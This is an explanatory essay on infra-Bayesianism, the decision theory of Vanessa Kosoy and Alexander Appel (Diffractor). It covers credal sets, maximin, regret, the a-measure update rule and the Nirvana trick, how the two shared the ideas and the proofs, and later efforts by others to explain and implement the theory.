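# How Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor divided the work on infra-Bayesianism

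## The two researchers and the theory they built

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly. A Bayesian agent, the standard model of rational learning, gives each hypothesis a probability and revises those probabilities as it makes observations. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of such distributions, and the agent judges each option by how it fares under the worst distribution in the set.

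Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory in August 2020 on LessWrong, where Appel posts as Diffractor. LessWrong is a discussion site where researchers post much of their work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and with filling in the proofs.

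### Kosoy's agenda and Appel's circle

When Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy for the podcast AXRP in March 2021, she had worked in software engineering for over fifteen years and had started alignment research about five years earlier. By then she was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long interested in the mathematics of alignment.

In 2018 Kosoy set out her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Her later restatement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), gives its goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, a researcher could model an AI design and prove, inside the model, that the design is aligned. The real machine might still break the model's assumptions. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. But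 with a proof, the remaining doubt would be about a stated list of assumptions, which people can check, rather than a chain of informal steps that might each hide a mistake. She does not think experiments alone are enough, because without a theory it is hard to know which results will carry over to larger or differently built systems.

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, favours the simple ones and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and much of the agenda lists how it differs from an agent that could exist. Real agents have limited computing power. They need guarantees about the one world they are in, whereas AIXI does well only on average over many worlds. They may also care about things they never observe. Nonrealizability, the problem infra-Bayesianism addresses, is one item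 on this list, and Kosoy complains that people often mistake it for the whole agenda.

Kosoy's earlier work on the problem concerned what she called incomplete models, which are convex sets of probability distributions (sets that contain every mixture of their members). MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced her main theorem about them. Given a countable list of incomplete models and a source that emits an endless sequence of observations, her forecaster produces predictions that converge to every model on the list that the source satisfies. A forum post, *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, obtains the same convergence from an imaginary betting market. Traders bet against any prices outside a model's set, and the forecaster chooses prices at which no trader can make unlimited profits. If the source satisfies the model, the prices must therefore settle into the set. The technique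 came from logical induction, a method developed at MIRI for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

That theorem covers only forecasting, in which the forecaster observes but never acts. An agent's actions change what it will see next, and it has to plan for that. The 2020 work was an attempt to handle agents as well.

Appel had related interests. The Diffractor profile on LessWrong lists sequences of posts on infra-Bayesianism, bargaining, and updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Kosoy and Appel were in contact by 2018, when Kosoy thanked Appel for pointing her to a theorem by Shalizi about Bayesian learners whose hypotheses are all wrong.

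Appel was also active in the discussion groups around MIRI. MIRI's MIRIx programme helped cover the basic expenses of outside groups working on open problems in AI safety. MIRI said a meeting could be anything from friends reading papers together over snacks to a research workshop lasting several days. In 2020, Appel invited readers to a Discord server called MIRIxDiscord for a group reading of the new posts, hoping to find collaborators, and personally sent the link to anyone who asked. As of 2024, MIRI had discontinued MIRIx.

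### Why an agent cannot hold a true description of its world

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, and nonrealizable if none does. Bayesian learners have strong guarantees in realizable problems. For instance, the merging-of-opinions theorem shows that their predictions converge to the right ones. The theorem doesn't apply to nonrealizable problems. Some substitutes, including Shalizi's, assume that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy objected in the interview with Filan that physical systems settle in this way at thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything interesting happens before that.

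An agent in the real world always faces a nonrealizable problem. One argument for this is that the agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent and much else, possibly including more complex agents. As Kosoy told Filan, "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

Self-reference is also a problem. A complete model of a world that contains the agent would include a prediction of the agent's next action, and the agent could consult that prediction and do the opposite. The same difficulty arises when someone else in the world predicts the agent, so Kosoy treats Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes that a reliable predictor has filled in advance, as a special case of nonrealizability.

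Engineers use false models every day, and these are often close enough. Some researchers account for this in their theorems by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest model. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out that such results typically need the model to be nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations tend to be good in some regions and useless in others. Another approach lets the environment change adversarially between trials, but many such problems would take an unmanageable amount of data to learn, and even the manageable ones need a simple description of each individual trial. Appel and Kosoy started from a third line of research, on robust decision processes, in which an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from a permitted set. Most earlier work of that kind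 assumed that the learner could train in an accurate simulation, whereas Appel and Kosoy wanted a learner that could learn only from the world itself.

### Credal sets and the worst case

Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and an agent suspects that every other bit is a 0. It has no idea what governs the remaining bits, which might come from a process too complex for any computer. The agent's suspicion can still be represented by the set of all probability distributions that give probability one to a 0 in each of the specified places, whatever they do elsewhere. The set is convex, because any mixture of two such distributions also gives those zeros probability one. It is also closed, meaning it contains its own limits. A closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one imprecise belief is called a credal set. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*,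 the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own, uses only credal sets for most of its length.

Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over the set. The average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about bits the agent knows nothing about. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent has a dogmatic belief in a simple world, because every hypothesis it can handle is computationally simple. It therefore gives simplicity a probability of one, and no evidence can change that. Treating the unknown bits as fair coin flips is a harmless way to express ignorance unless somebody who knows the bits offers bets on them. An agent that believes the flips are fair will accept any odds slightly better than even, and it can lose every time.

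An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior, but over sets. One hypothesis might be that the even-numbered bits are all 0, another that they are all 1, and another that they spell out the digits of pi. If the real sequence is in one of these sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

A credal set can give each of the agent's options a range of expected rewards, so the agent needs a rule for ranking them. Kosoy and Appel use maximin, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected reward. This is like playing against an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst member of the set. The 2020 *Introduction* names this adversary Murphy.

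An example shows how maximin differs from averaging. An agent can take 0.6 points for certain or a bet that pays one point if some event does not happen. The event's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45, an interval Kosoy used as an example in the interview, so the bet is worth between 0.55 and 0.7 points in expectation. A maximin agent takes the certain 0.6 because the bet's expected value could be as low as 0.55. A Bayesian who settled on the middle of the interval would value the bet at 0.625 and accept it. The maximin agent gives up some reward in the middling cases for a higher minimum in the bad ones.

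Murphy is used to calculate the minimum an agent is guaranteed, and the rule does not require the world to be hostile. In a kinder environment the agent does better than its guarantee. If a hypothesis permits everything, though, all options have the same worst case and maximin cannot choose between them. Hypotheses therefore need to be broad enough to be true but specific enough to distinguish one action from another. Appel and Kosoy's example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it may have only a set of distributions for the people in the house, since they can react to it in ways it cannot foresee.

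Credal sets come from imprecise probability, an established field with uses in mathematical economics. Kosoy told Filan she had read little of it when she had the idea. She said the new parts were the link to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards, and a generalisation beyond credal sets. The generalisation was necessary because an agent that updates every distribution in a credal set separately can end up preferring an action that its best plan ruled out. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires an agent's actions after an update to agree with the plan that was best before it. To restore dynamic consistency, the pair used more general objects, which they named infradistributions.

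### Regret

A learner does not know at the start which hypothesis is true, and finding out costs reward. Regret measures the cost. It is the reward a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark, and the benchmark here is the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. In slightly simplified notation, Appel and Kosoy define it as follows:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \models M}\big( T\,V_M - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}[R_T] \big), \qquad V_M = \max_{a}\,\min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]$$

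Here π is the learning algorithm, T is the number of rounds, and M is a hypothesis, which assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. V_M is the maximin value of one round, which is the expected reward r of the best action when each action is evaluated under the worst distribution μ in its credal set. The first part of the bracket is therefore the expected reward that a maximin player who knows M could guarantee over all T rounds. R_T is the total reward the learner collects in those rounds, and the second part is the expected value of R_T when π acts in the environment θ. The outer maximum runs over every environment θ consistent with M, including environments that respond to the learner's past actions.

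In the betting example, the informed player takes the certain 0.6 points in each of 100 rounds and collects 60. Suppose a learner spends the first 20 rounds betting that the event will happen, which is worth 0.3 points a round in the worst case, and then switches to the certain payment. Its worst-case total is 6 + 48 = 54 points, so its regret is 6. If a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in that sense it has learned the hypothesis.

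Work on adversarial reinforcement learning usually compares the learner with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy rejected that benchmark because, in some families of problems, every learner's regret against it grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Their weaker benchmark avoids this problem but is still somewhat demanding. Several hypotheses can be true of the same world at once, and a learner with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees.

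### A problem that needs judgement and proof

Nonrealizability was one of several open problems on Kosoy's list. Another was traps, the irreversible mistakes that a learner cannot learn from. Her general case for the agenda does not settle which problem deserved years of work. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she argues that any fundamental question about agency bears on alignment, because an AI that lacks some aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI that has it for reasons nobody understands is probably unaligned. If she is right, that supports work on every item on the list equally, and choosing among them is a matter of judgement.

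The definitions then had to survive contact with proofs. The 2020 posts rebuild expectation, updating, priors and Bayes' theorem for the new objects, and each piece needs long technical arguments. A flawless theorem about a badly chosen kind of regret would say little about whether an AI is safe, while a well-chosen definition with a broken proof behind it would give false comfort. One person can have both skills, but nothing guarantees it. Kosoy and Appel make a useful case for studying how two people can share such work, because they said publicly who did what and left several years of dated results:

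- August 2020: *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the motivation and plan of the theory.
- 27 August 2020: *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, the counterpart of ordinary probability theory.
- 27 August 2020: *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, the extension to agents that act.
- 28 March 2021: *Inframeasures and Domain Theory*, a further instalment on the mathematical foundations.
- 6 April 2021: *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, on the different forms that a hypothesis can take.
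- 10 April 2025: *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the forum announcement of a joint paper.
- 27 June 2025: *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, the dated text of that paper, with general bounds on regret.

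## Choosing the problem and proving the theorems in 2020

In the 2020 *Introduction*, Appel recalls finding Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models interesting and deciding they deserved one short write-up. But when the two got into the mathematical details, "it didn't really work". Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post turned into five months of work. The resulting sequence on infra-Bayesianism replaced all the earlier posts on incomplete models.

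Appel does not say exactly what went wrong, but the problem was probably updating. Kosoy's earlier work had shown how to forecast with sets of distributions, and another earlier post, *Reinforcement Learning With Imperceptible Rewards*, had supplied a suitable space of environments for an agent to act in. But according to the *Introduction*, the pair could not find a good rule for updating a set of environments after an observation.

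Kosoy gave Filan the same reason in 2021. A maximin plan often hedges, giving up some reward in one situation so that no situation goes too badly. An agent that updates each distribution separately stops considering the other situations and drops the hedge. It could avoid this by fixing its policy at the start and never updating, but Appel and Kosoy wanted both a sensible way to update and dynamic consistency. This combination was the first of three requirements they set for the new theory.

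### A coin and two environments

The *Introduction* explains the requirement with a small example. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It could be in either of two environments, and it has no probabilities for them. In COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side the coin landed on and 0 for naming the other. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

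There are four possible plans, with these expected rewards before the coin lands:

| Says if heads | Says if tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees 0.5. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates in the obvious way. Both environments gave heads the same probability, so both are still possible. Saying "heads" scores 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" scores 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each option has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". If it breaks the tie by saying "heads", it has followed a plan that guaranteed only half as much as the best one.

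Suppose that saying "heads" after heads in REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0. The best plan is still to say "tails" after heads, which guarantees 0.5, while the plan of saying "heads" guarantees 0.3. But the naively updated agent, which was indifferent under the original payoffs, now prefers "heads", because the worst case for "heads" is 0.1 and the worst case for "tails" is 0.

The naive update goes wrong because it leaves out what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. An agent that planned to say "tails" in that case would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Tails had a probability of one half, so that branch contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent has to add these amounts back when it compares its options after heads. In the original example, saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25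 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5. The agent again prefers "tails", and these values match the first two rows of the table.

The right choice after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have done after tails. If it had foolishly planned to say "heads" after tails, the tails branch would have contributed nothing in COPY. Saying "heads" now would then guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so the agent should say "heads". Ordinary Bayesian updating has no such dependence, because with a single distribution the other branch adds the same amount to every option and cancels out. Under maximin, the other branch can change which environment is worst.

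### From the example to a theorem

A belief in the new theory must therefore record both the reward from branches that did not occur and the probability each environment assigned to the observation. In the coin example, both environments assigned heads a probability of one half. If one had assigned it 0.9 and the other 0.1, rescaling each distribution to add up to 1 would have erased the difference.

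Appel and Kosoy replaced each distribution in the set with a pair (m, b), which they call an a-measure. Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total does not have to be 1, and b is a constant. To evaluate an option, the agent calculates the expected reward under m, adds b, and takes the lowest result over all the pairs in the set.

The update rule appears as a definition in *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* (2020). In simplified notation, an agent with reward function U that has observed the history h changes each pair as follows:

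$$(m,\, b)\;\longmapsto\;\frac{1}{P}\Big(m_h,\;\; b + m_{\neg h}(U) - v\Big)$$

Here m_h is the part of the measure on histories that begin with h, and m_¬h(U) is the reward expected on all other histories, given what the agent would have done there. The rule adds that reward to the constant b. The terms v and P only change the scale. The number v is the lowest value of b + m_¬h(U) in the set, and subtracting it makes the smallest constant zero. P is the difference between two guarantees, one calculated as if everything after h gave a reward of 1 and the other as if it gave a reward of 0. P corresponds to the probability of the observation in Bayes' theorem.

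In the coin example, v is 0.25 and P is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. After the update, both environments give heads a probability of 1, COPY has a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has a constant of 0. Saying "heads" is worth 1.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 1. The guarantees are 0 and 0.5. They differ from the guarantees in the table, but a proposition in the same post connects the two sets of numbers:

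$$\text{value from the start} = v + P \times \text{value after the update}$$

This gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 for "heads" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "tails", as it should. Since P is positive, the formula cannot change the order of two options. This is Theorem 5, which Appel and Kosoy named Dynamic Consistency. If the updated agent thinks any alternative way of continuing a policy after h is better, worse or equally good, it would have agreed before it observed anything.

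The drawback is that the agent must know its reward function and its whole policy for situations that did not arise. Kosoy pointed this out to Filan as the interesting difference from Bayesian updating. Appel conceded in *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* that real agents lack this knowledge, and described the requirement as part of a theoretical gold standard.

P also removes hopeless hypotheses from the prior. If a hypothesis implies that the agent is doomed whatever it does, its P is zero once the agent updates. A reader of the *Introduction* worried about a meteor that might kill the agent at any moment. Appel replied that an agent with a 95% belief in an ordinary gambling problem and a 5% belief that anything could happen, including a meteor strike, behaves much as if the gambling problem were certain. The reader objected that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, might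 still have value before the meteor hit. Appel agreed that this would matter to an agent with no probabilities at all for the meteor, but thought that with a 5% belief it would rarely change the decision.

### Agenda-setter and prover

According to the *Introduction*, Appel "typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches", and Kosoy "originated almost all of the ideas and theorems". Appel adds that the sequence was a true joint effort and would not exist without both of them. Alex Mennen's feedback made the drafts easier to understand, and two other people helped a little with the editing.

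The general direction came from Kosoy's agenda, and Appel did much of the detailed proof work. Kosoy also came up with most of the theorems, and presumably the proof sketches, although Appel does not say whose they were. A proof sketch outlines why a theorem should hold but leaves the detailed steps to be supplied and checked, so whoever wrote the sketches had already done part of the proving.

The label also understates Appel's role, since Appel chose to start the project. Kosoy had published on incomplete models two years earlier and had kept posting about them, and Appel thought the posts were worth pulling together. Appel's attempt to write out the details exposed the fault, which a loose summary might have left hidden for longer, and this led Kosoy to find the better theory.

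All of this rests on a short account by Appel, with no log of drafts to check it against. Appel may have been generous to Kosoy, or may have oversimplified five months of back-and-forth. Kosoy's remarks to Filan the following year fit the account. She spoke of "when I had the idea" of building on imprecise probability, but said "we were thinking about" how to do the update rule. Neither has said who first saw that the old approach failed, or who thought of adding the constant.

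When a reader asked in the comments under the 2020 posts what the theory was for, Appel answered and mentioned that Kosoy wanted a further point included, which would have to wait until Appel had fully worked it out again. Evidently Kosoy had a say in the exposition too, and Appel wanted to understand her points before passing them on.

The second of the three requirements was that two sets should count as the same belief if they give the same worst case for every reward function. To meet it, Appel and Kosoy enlarged each set with all the redundant points that never affect a worst case. There was more than one way to do this, and Appel remembered in another comment that the two of them changed their minds about three times over which was better, as new results favoured one and then the other. They chose this definition together, and could not settle it before the proving began.

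### Two processes in a loop

When Filan interviewed her again for *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said her research consists of translating philosophical or informal problems into mathematics and solving the mathematical problems that result. If a model leads to conclusions that make no sense for its intended use, she revises the assumptions. Sometimes playing with the mathematics also suggests a better assumption or a new way to think about the informal idea.

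Kosoy starts with the most drastic simplifications she can find that still leave something to prove. She judges this by whether the result takes real work or just follows from her definitions. Once she has a first result, she removes the simplifying assumptions step by step, and eventually tries to merge solutions to problems she had treated separately.

The coin example fits the first kind of correction well. A credal set with ordinary updating was good mathematics, but it made the agent indifferent to a choice that mattered for its own plan, which was a reason to change what counted as a belief. In the same interview, Kosoy acknowledged that economists had already published an equivalent update rule in different mathematical language.

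The Nirvana trick is the best-documented case of the second kind of correction, and it addresses the last of the three requirements. Appel and Kosoy wanted to handle problems in which someone predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take only the first of two boxes or take both. The first box contains a million dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second always contains a thousand dollars. Standard hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe how an environment responds to actions, so they can't directly state that the predictor is right about the agent's policy.

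The trick is to include an environment for every possible prediction, and to pretend that an agent who proves a prediction wrong receives infinite reward, or Nirvana. Murphy will then never choose an environment with a wrong prediction. Since the prediction is correct in the worst case, the agent gets a million dollars if it takes one box and a thousand if it takes both, so it takes one.

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that she had introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device. The pair later noticed that it followed automatically if they allowed a hypothesis to contain an empty set of distributions, meaning that an event is impossible, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite. Appel wrote afterwards that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

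The mathematics also showed that the trick fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent. Suppose a perfect predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the first one full, and therefore leaves it empty. The agent never sees the first box full and so can't prove the prediction wrong, which means Murphy can use the false prediction after all. The basic theory only handles problems in which nothing depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. Kosoy suggested to Filan that this might be a reasonable definition of a fair problem, but she was not sure. The pair found two ways around the limit, using infinitesimal probabilities or an agent that sometimes acts at random, but Kosoy considered both a little hacky.

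Kosoy and Appel seem to have divided the work at the point where a theorem had a rough argument but not yet a complete proof. They cannot have divided it earlier, by taking one half of the loop each, because Kosoy's 2022 description of her own research includes both halves.

That last stretch can change the result. The *Introduction* promised a counterpart of the Complete Class Theorem, a classical result that any policy that no rival matches or beats in every state of the world is the best one for some probability distribution over the states. Appel and Kosoy hoped to prove something much stronger, that a single infradistribution could reproduce an entire ranking of policies, provided the ranking satisfied a convexity condition. *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* sketches the argument. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different states, draws a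 kind of contour map with the better policies higher up, then uses a known technique to bend the map into a concave shape. The technique has three conditions. Two looked fine, but Appel called the third "nightmarish", and the pair published the result as a conjecture.

They did prove a weaker version, in which only the top policy has to be correct. Each rival's score is its payoff minus the chosen policy's payoff, in the state where that difference is lowest. The chosen policy scores zero against itself. Any rival with different payoffs must do worse in at least one state, so its score is negative. This scoring function is concave, so after rescaling it corresponds to an infradistribution, and the chosen policy is the best one under it.

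## Writing the results so that others can check and use them

Appel and Kosoy released the 2020 sequence as eight posts in under a day. Three of them explain the theory and five contain the proofs. The index page LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* has an estimated reading time, a vote total and a comment count for each one:

| Post | Minutes | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 14 | 111 | 62 |
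| Basic Inframeasure Theory | 29 | 41 | 20 |
| Belief Functions And Decision Theory | 39 | 22 | 7 |
| Proofs 1.1 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 1.2 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 2.1 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 2.2 | 46 | 8 | 0 |
| Proofs 2.3 | 31 | 8 | 0 |

The explanatory posts take 82 minutes to read and the proofs take 153, so proofs make up about 65% of the total. Most of the proof time is in the second batch, which supports the theory of agents that act and has 113 minutes of proofs for 39 minutes of explanation.

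Reading time measures length and not effort, and here the two are far apart. The makers of *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2022 video series for beginners, spent about 400 hours between them learning the theory before they started. At the listed pace the eight posts take just under four hours. (They may have studied later posts as well.)

Votes measure how much attention a post got, not how good it is or whether the voters followed the argument. One reviewer of the *Introduction* called the sequence a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency, and added, "I say this without actually understanding it." The lack of comments under the proofs is more worrying, because a reader who found a gap would naturally report it there. But readers could also ask Appel privately, so some checking may not be public.

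### What a reader had to supply

Appel warned at the start of the first batch of proofs that it wasn't very readable and that the second was worse. After spending a month becoming fluent in the concepts, Appel suspected that the argument skipped steps other people would need. The proofs were also so long that Appel had done little editing. Appel offered to guide readers through them if they sent a message and joined the Discord server. In December 2020 Appel posted another batch, *LBIT Proofs 1*, and again advised readers to get in touch first because the proofs "aren't very edited".

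Theorem 3 is typical of the August proofs. It helps establish the pair's second requirement, that sets with the same worst cases count as the same belief. Appel adds the redundant points to both sets and assumes that the sets still differ, so that one contains a point outside the other. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about separating a point from a convex set, then gives a linear function that is lower at that point than anywhere in the other set.

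Appel has to show that this function corresponds to a reward function. If it were negative at one of the points used to enlarge the sets, adding larger and larger multiples of that point to a member of the other set would lower the function's value without limit, while never leaving that set. The separated point would then no longer have the lowest value. So the function is never negative at those points, and by an earlier theorem, any such function corresponds to a reward function. That reward function has different worst cases over the two sets.

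The argument is short once someone lays it out, and Appel begins many of the proofs with a sketch of the strategy. Readers still need a working knowledge of functional analysis, which extends linear algebra to infinitely many dimensions. The order is also awkward, because the first lemma in the batch depends on Lemma 5, which comes later, and Appel has to assure readers that the reasoning isn't circular.

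### Five years of explanations

The first remedy was the group reading on Discord, which could help only the people who turned up while Appel had time for them. In January 2021 Adam Shimi posted a 24-minute summary called *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, after Kosoy and Appel answered all his questions. It related the theory to earlier literature and outlined the sequence, then followed one line of argument through it to Newcomb's problem.

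Shimi's most useful simplification was to assume a finite number of possible outcomes, which reduces the functional analysis to linear algebra. A measure over n outcomes is then a list of n numbers, and an a-measure is the same list with one more number for the constant. To find the worst case over a set of a-measures, one multiplies each outcome's measure by its reward, adds the results and the constant, and takes the lowest total. Shimi also stated explicitly what the original posts had not, that under certain conditions the sets used in the decision-theory post are the infradistributions defined in the previous post.

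In March 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, wrote that several people had "bounced off" the existing posts, and that he was tempted to think almost everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three and returned to his notes more than once, but he still could not confidently use the concepts in his own research. He thought the problem was worth paying to fix because the theory provides guarantees about an agent's decisions, while logical induction provides them only about its predictions.

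LessWrong's *Careers* page lists Kosoy and Appel as joint posters of the advertisement. They wanted a good editor who could fully understand the mathematics. The work would probably include writing a new explanation from the ground up and helping with a textbook and an exercise sheet. Few people have both skills, and commenters disagreed about how to pay for the work. Some proposed a bounty. One replied that few people would take on such a long project for the chance of a prize, and another guessed that a few hundred-hour tasks might cost $50,000 to $100,000. When somebody later asked whether the post had led to a hire who produced anything, the reply was only "Yes", with no name or title given.

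The textbook was Appel's own project. In a later review of the *Introduction*, Appel still endorsed the research but thought much of it could be explained better from scratch, and was writing a "living textbook" that would grow with the theory. Someone who wanted to use it for a course asked if there was a public version. Appel instead offered exercises that let a reader reinvent a good part of the theory, and thought that working through them taught more than "slogging through the old posts". The exercises weren't public either. Appel couldn't judge their difficulty until people had worked through all of them, which few had, and in the meantime sent the link to people individually.

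Appel, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod finally released the first exercise sheet, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, in September 2022, for readers who wanted to learn to prove new results. It builds up to the fundamental theorem of inframeasures, which they acknowledge in the introduction is some distance from much of the later work. They planned to release more sheets, unpolished if necessary. LessWrong's index of the topic runs to December 2025 and lists neither a second part nor a textbook. Appel may have shared both elsewhere, but a newcomer using the index would not find them.

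The video series came from a summer research fellowship in which Appel was the mentor, and it came out three weeks after the exercises. It has 140 points, more than the original *Introduction*. By then other people were doing most of the explaining. On LessWrong, David Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023, with a technical companion comparing the theory's performance guarantees with those of classical learning theory. The review has 109 points and the companion 9, a gap similar to the one between the *Introduction* and its proofs. In April Matolcsi added a nine-minute non-technical explanation, the kind of guide that a theory's originators normally have to write themselves. It has 66 points. He also published a separate post objecting to a principle that he thought the theory led to.

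In March 2023 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and he announced the result in May. Game theory suited this because many more people know it than know inframeasures, and maximin already describes play against an opponent. *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, which came out that September, was pitched at roughly the level of a high-school probability class and included exercises with answers. Its author posted it "80%-baked", with the answer sheet unfinished.

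A notice at the top of the *Introduction* now refers beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). It says that the 2020 notation is obsolete and that Kosoy and Appel did not design their sequence for teaching, although some of its results appear nowhere else. Gelb presents the case against Bayesian agents and teaches ordinary reinforcement learning before introducing credal sets. Gelb's agents minimise losses instead of maximising rewards, so maximin becomes minimax.

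The fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies credal sets to Markov decision processes, the usual model of an agent whose actions move it between states. Each action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state. An agent can therefore group many detailed states together, treat what happens inside each group as unknown, and still have a performance guarantee in the full process. The more general objects that took up most of the 2020 posts appear only in the fifth part, where Gelb applies them to Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

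Gelb's five explanatory posts take 79 minutes to read by LessWrong's estimate, almost the same as the three from 2020. The separate proof sections take another 24 minutes, about 23% of the total. The proofs are shorter partly because Gelb works mainly with simpler objects and reports some known results without deriving them. Even so, a beginner reaches a usable definition of learning without first working through inframeasures.

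### An update rule that economists already had

Others had trouble reading Kosoy and Appel's work, and the two had themselves missed work written in another field's language. Under Demski's advertisement, one commenter told another that imprecise probability had lacked a good way to update and that infra-Bayesianism supplied one. Kosoy corrected this by pointing to an update rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1993, which she also mentioned to Filan. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a belief by how it ranks actions and use neither a-measures nor Kosoy and Appel's other formalism.

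Another group reached the same rule from different definitions, so the rule that had forced Kosoy and Diffractor to rebuild the theory was not original. The agreement also makes the rule more trustworthy, and it is a better public check than any the proof posts had received.

Kosoy still thought the main novelty was the link to reinforcement learning. She also considered some of the theory's consequences new, such as how the agents behave in problems like Newcomb's, as well as extensions such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, which treats the agent as part of the physical world. She wasn't sure the theory needed a good update rule. Good learning algorithms seemed to her more important in practice, and she had only begun to work on them.

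Her first results concerned bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For a linear version, she had an algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, or logarithmically when a suitably defined gap separates the best option from the rest. Both rates are slow enough to count as learning. She also pointed out that a 2020 paper on zero-sum games by Tian and colleagues could be read as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes, so she could use that result too once somebody had translated it.

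### An agent built from the published work

If the write-ups had become usable, strangers should have been able to build something from them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The fifteen authors worked in a stream of the SPAR research programme under Paul Rapoport. They cite the 2020 posts and two of Gelb's, and credit no help from Kosoy or Appel. They may have had an informal conversation that they didn't mention, but they seem to be outsiders who learned the theory mainly by reading.

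Aryal and colleagues' agent stores a belief, which is a set of a-measures, as a finite list of the set's corner points. This is enough because the worst case always occurs at a corner and the basic update moves corners to corners without creating new ones. As a first check, they gave the agent a single a-measure, which should make it behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent. In four bandit problems, its choices and regret exactly matched a Bayesian agent's. This tests the finite version of the update rule, but not the infinite-dimensional theorems behind it.

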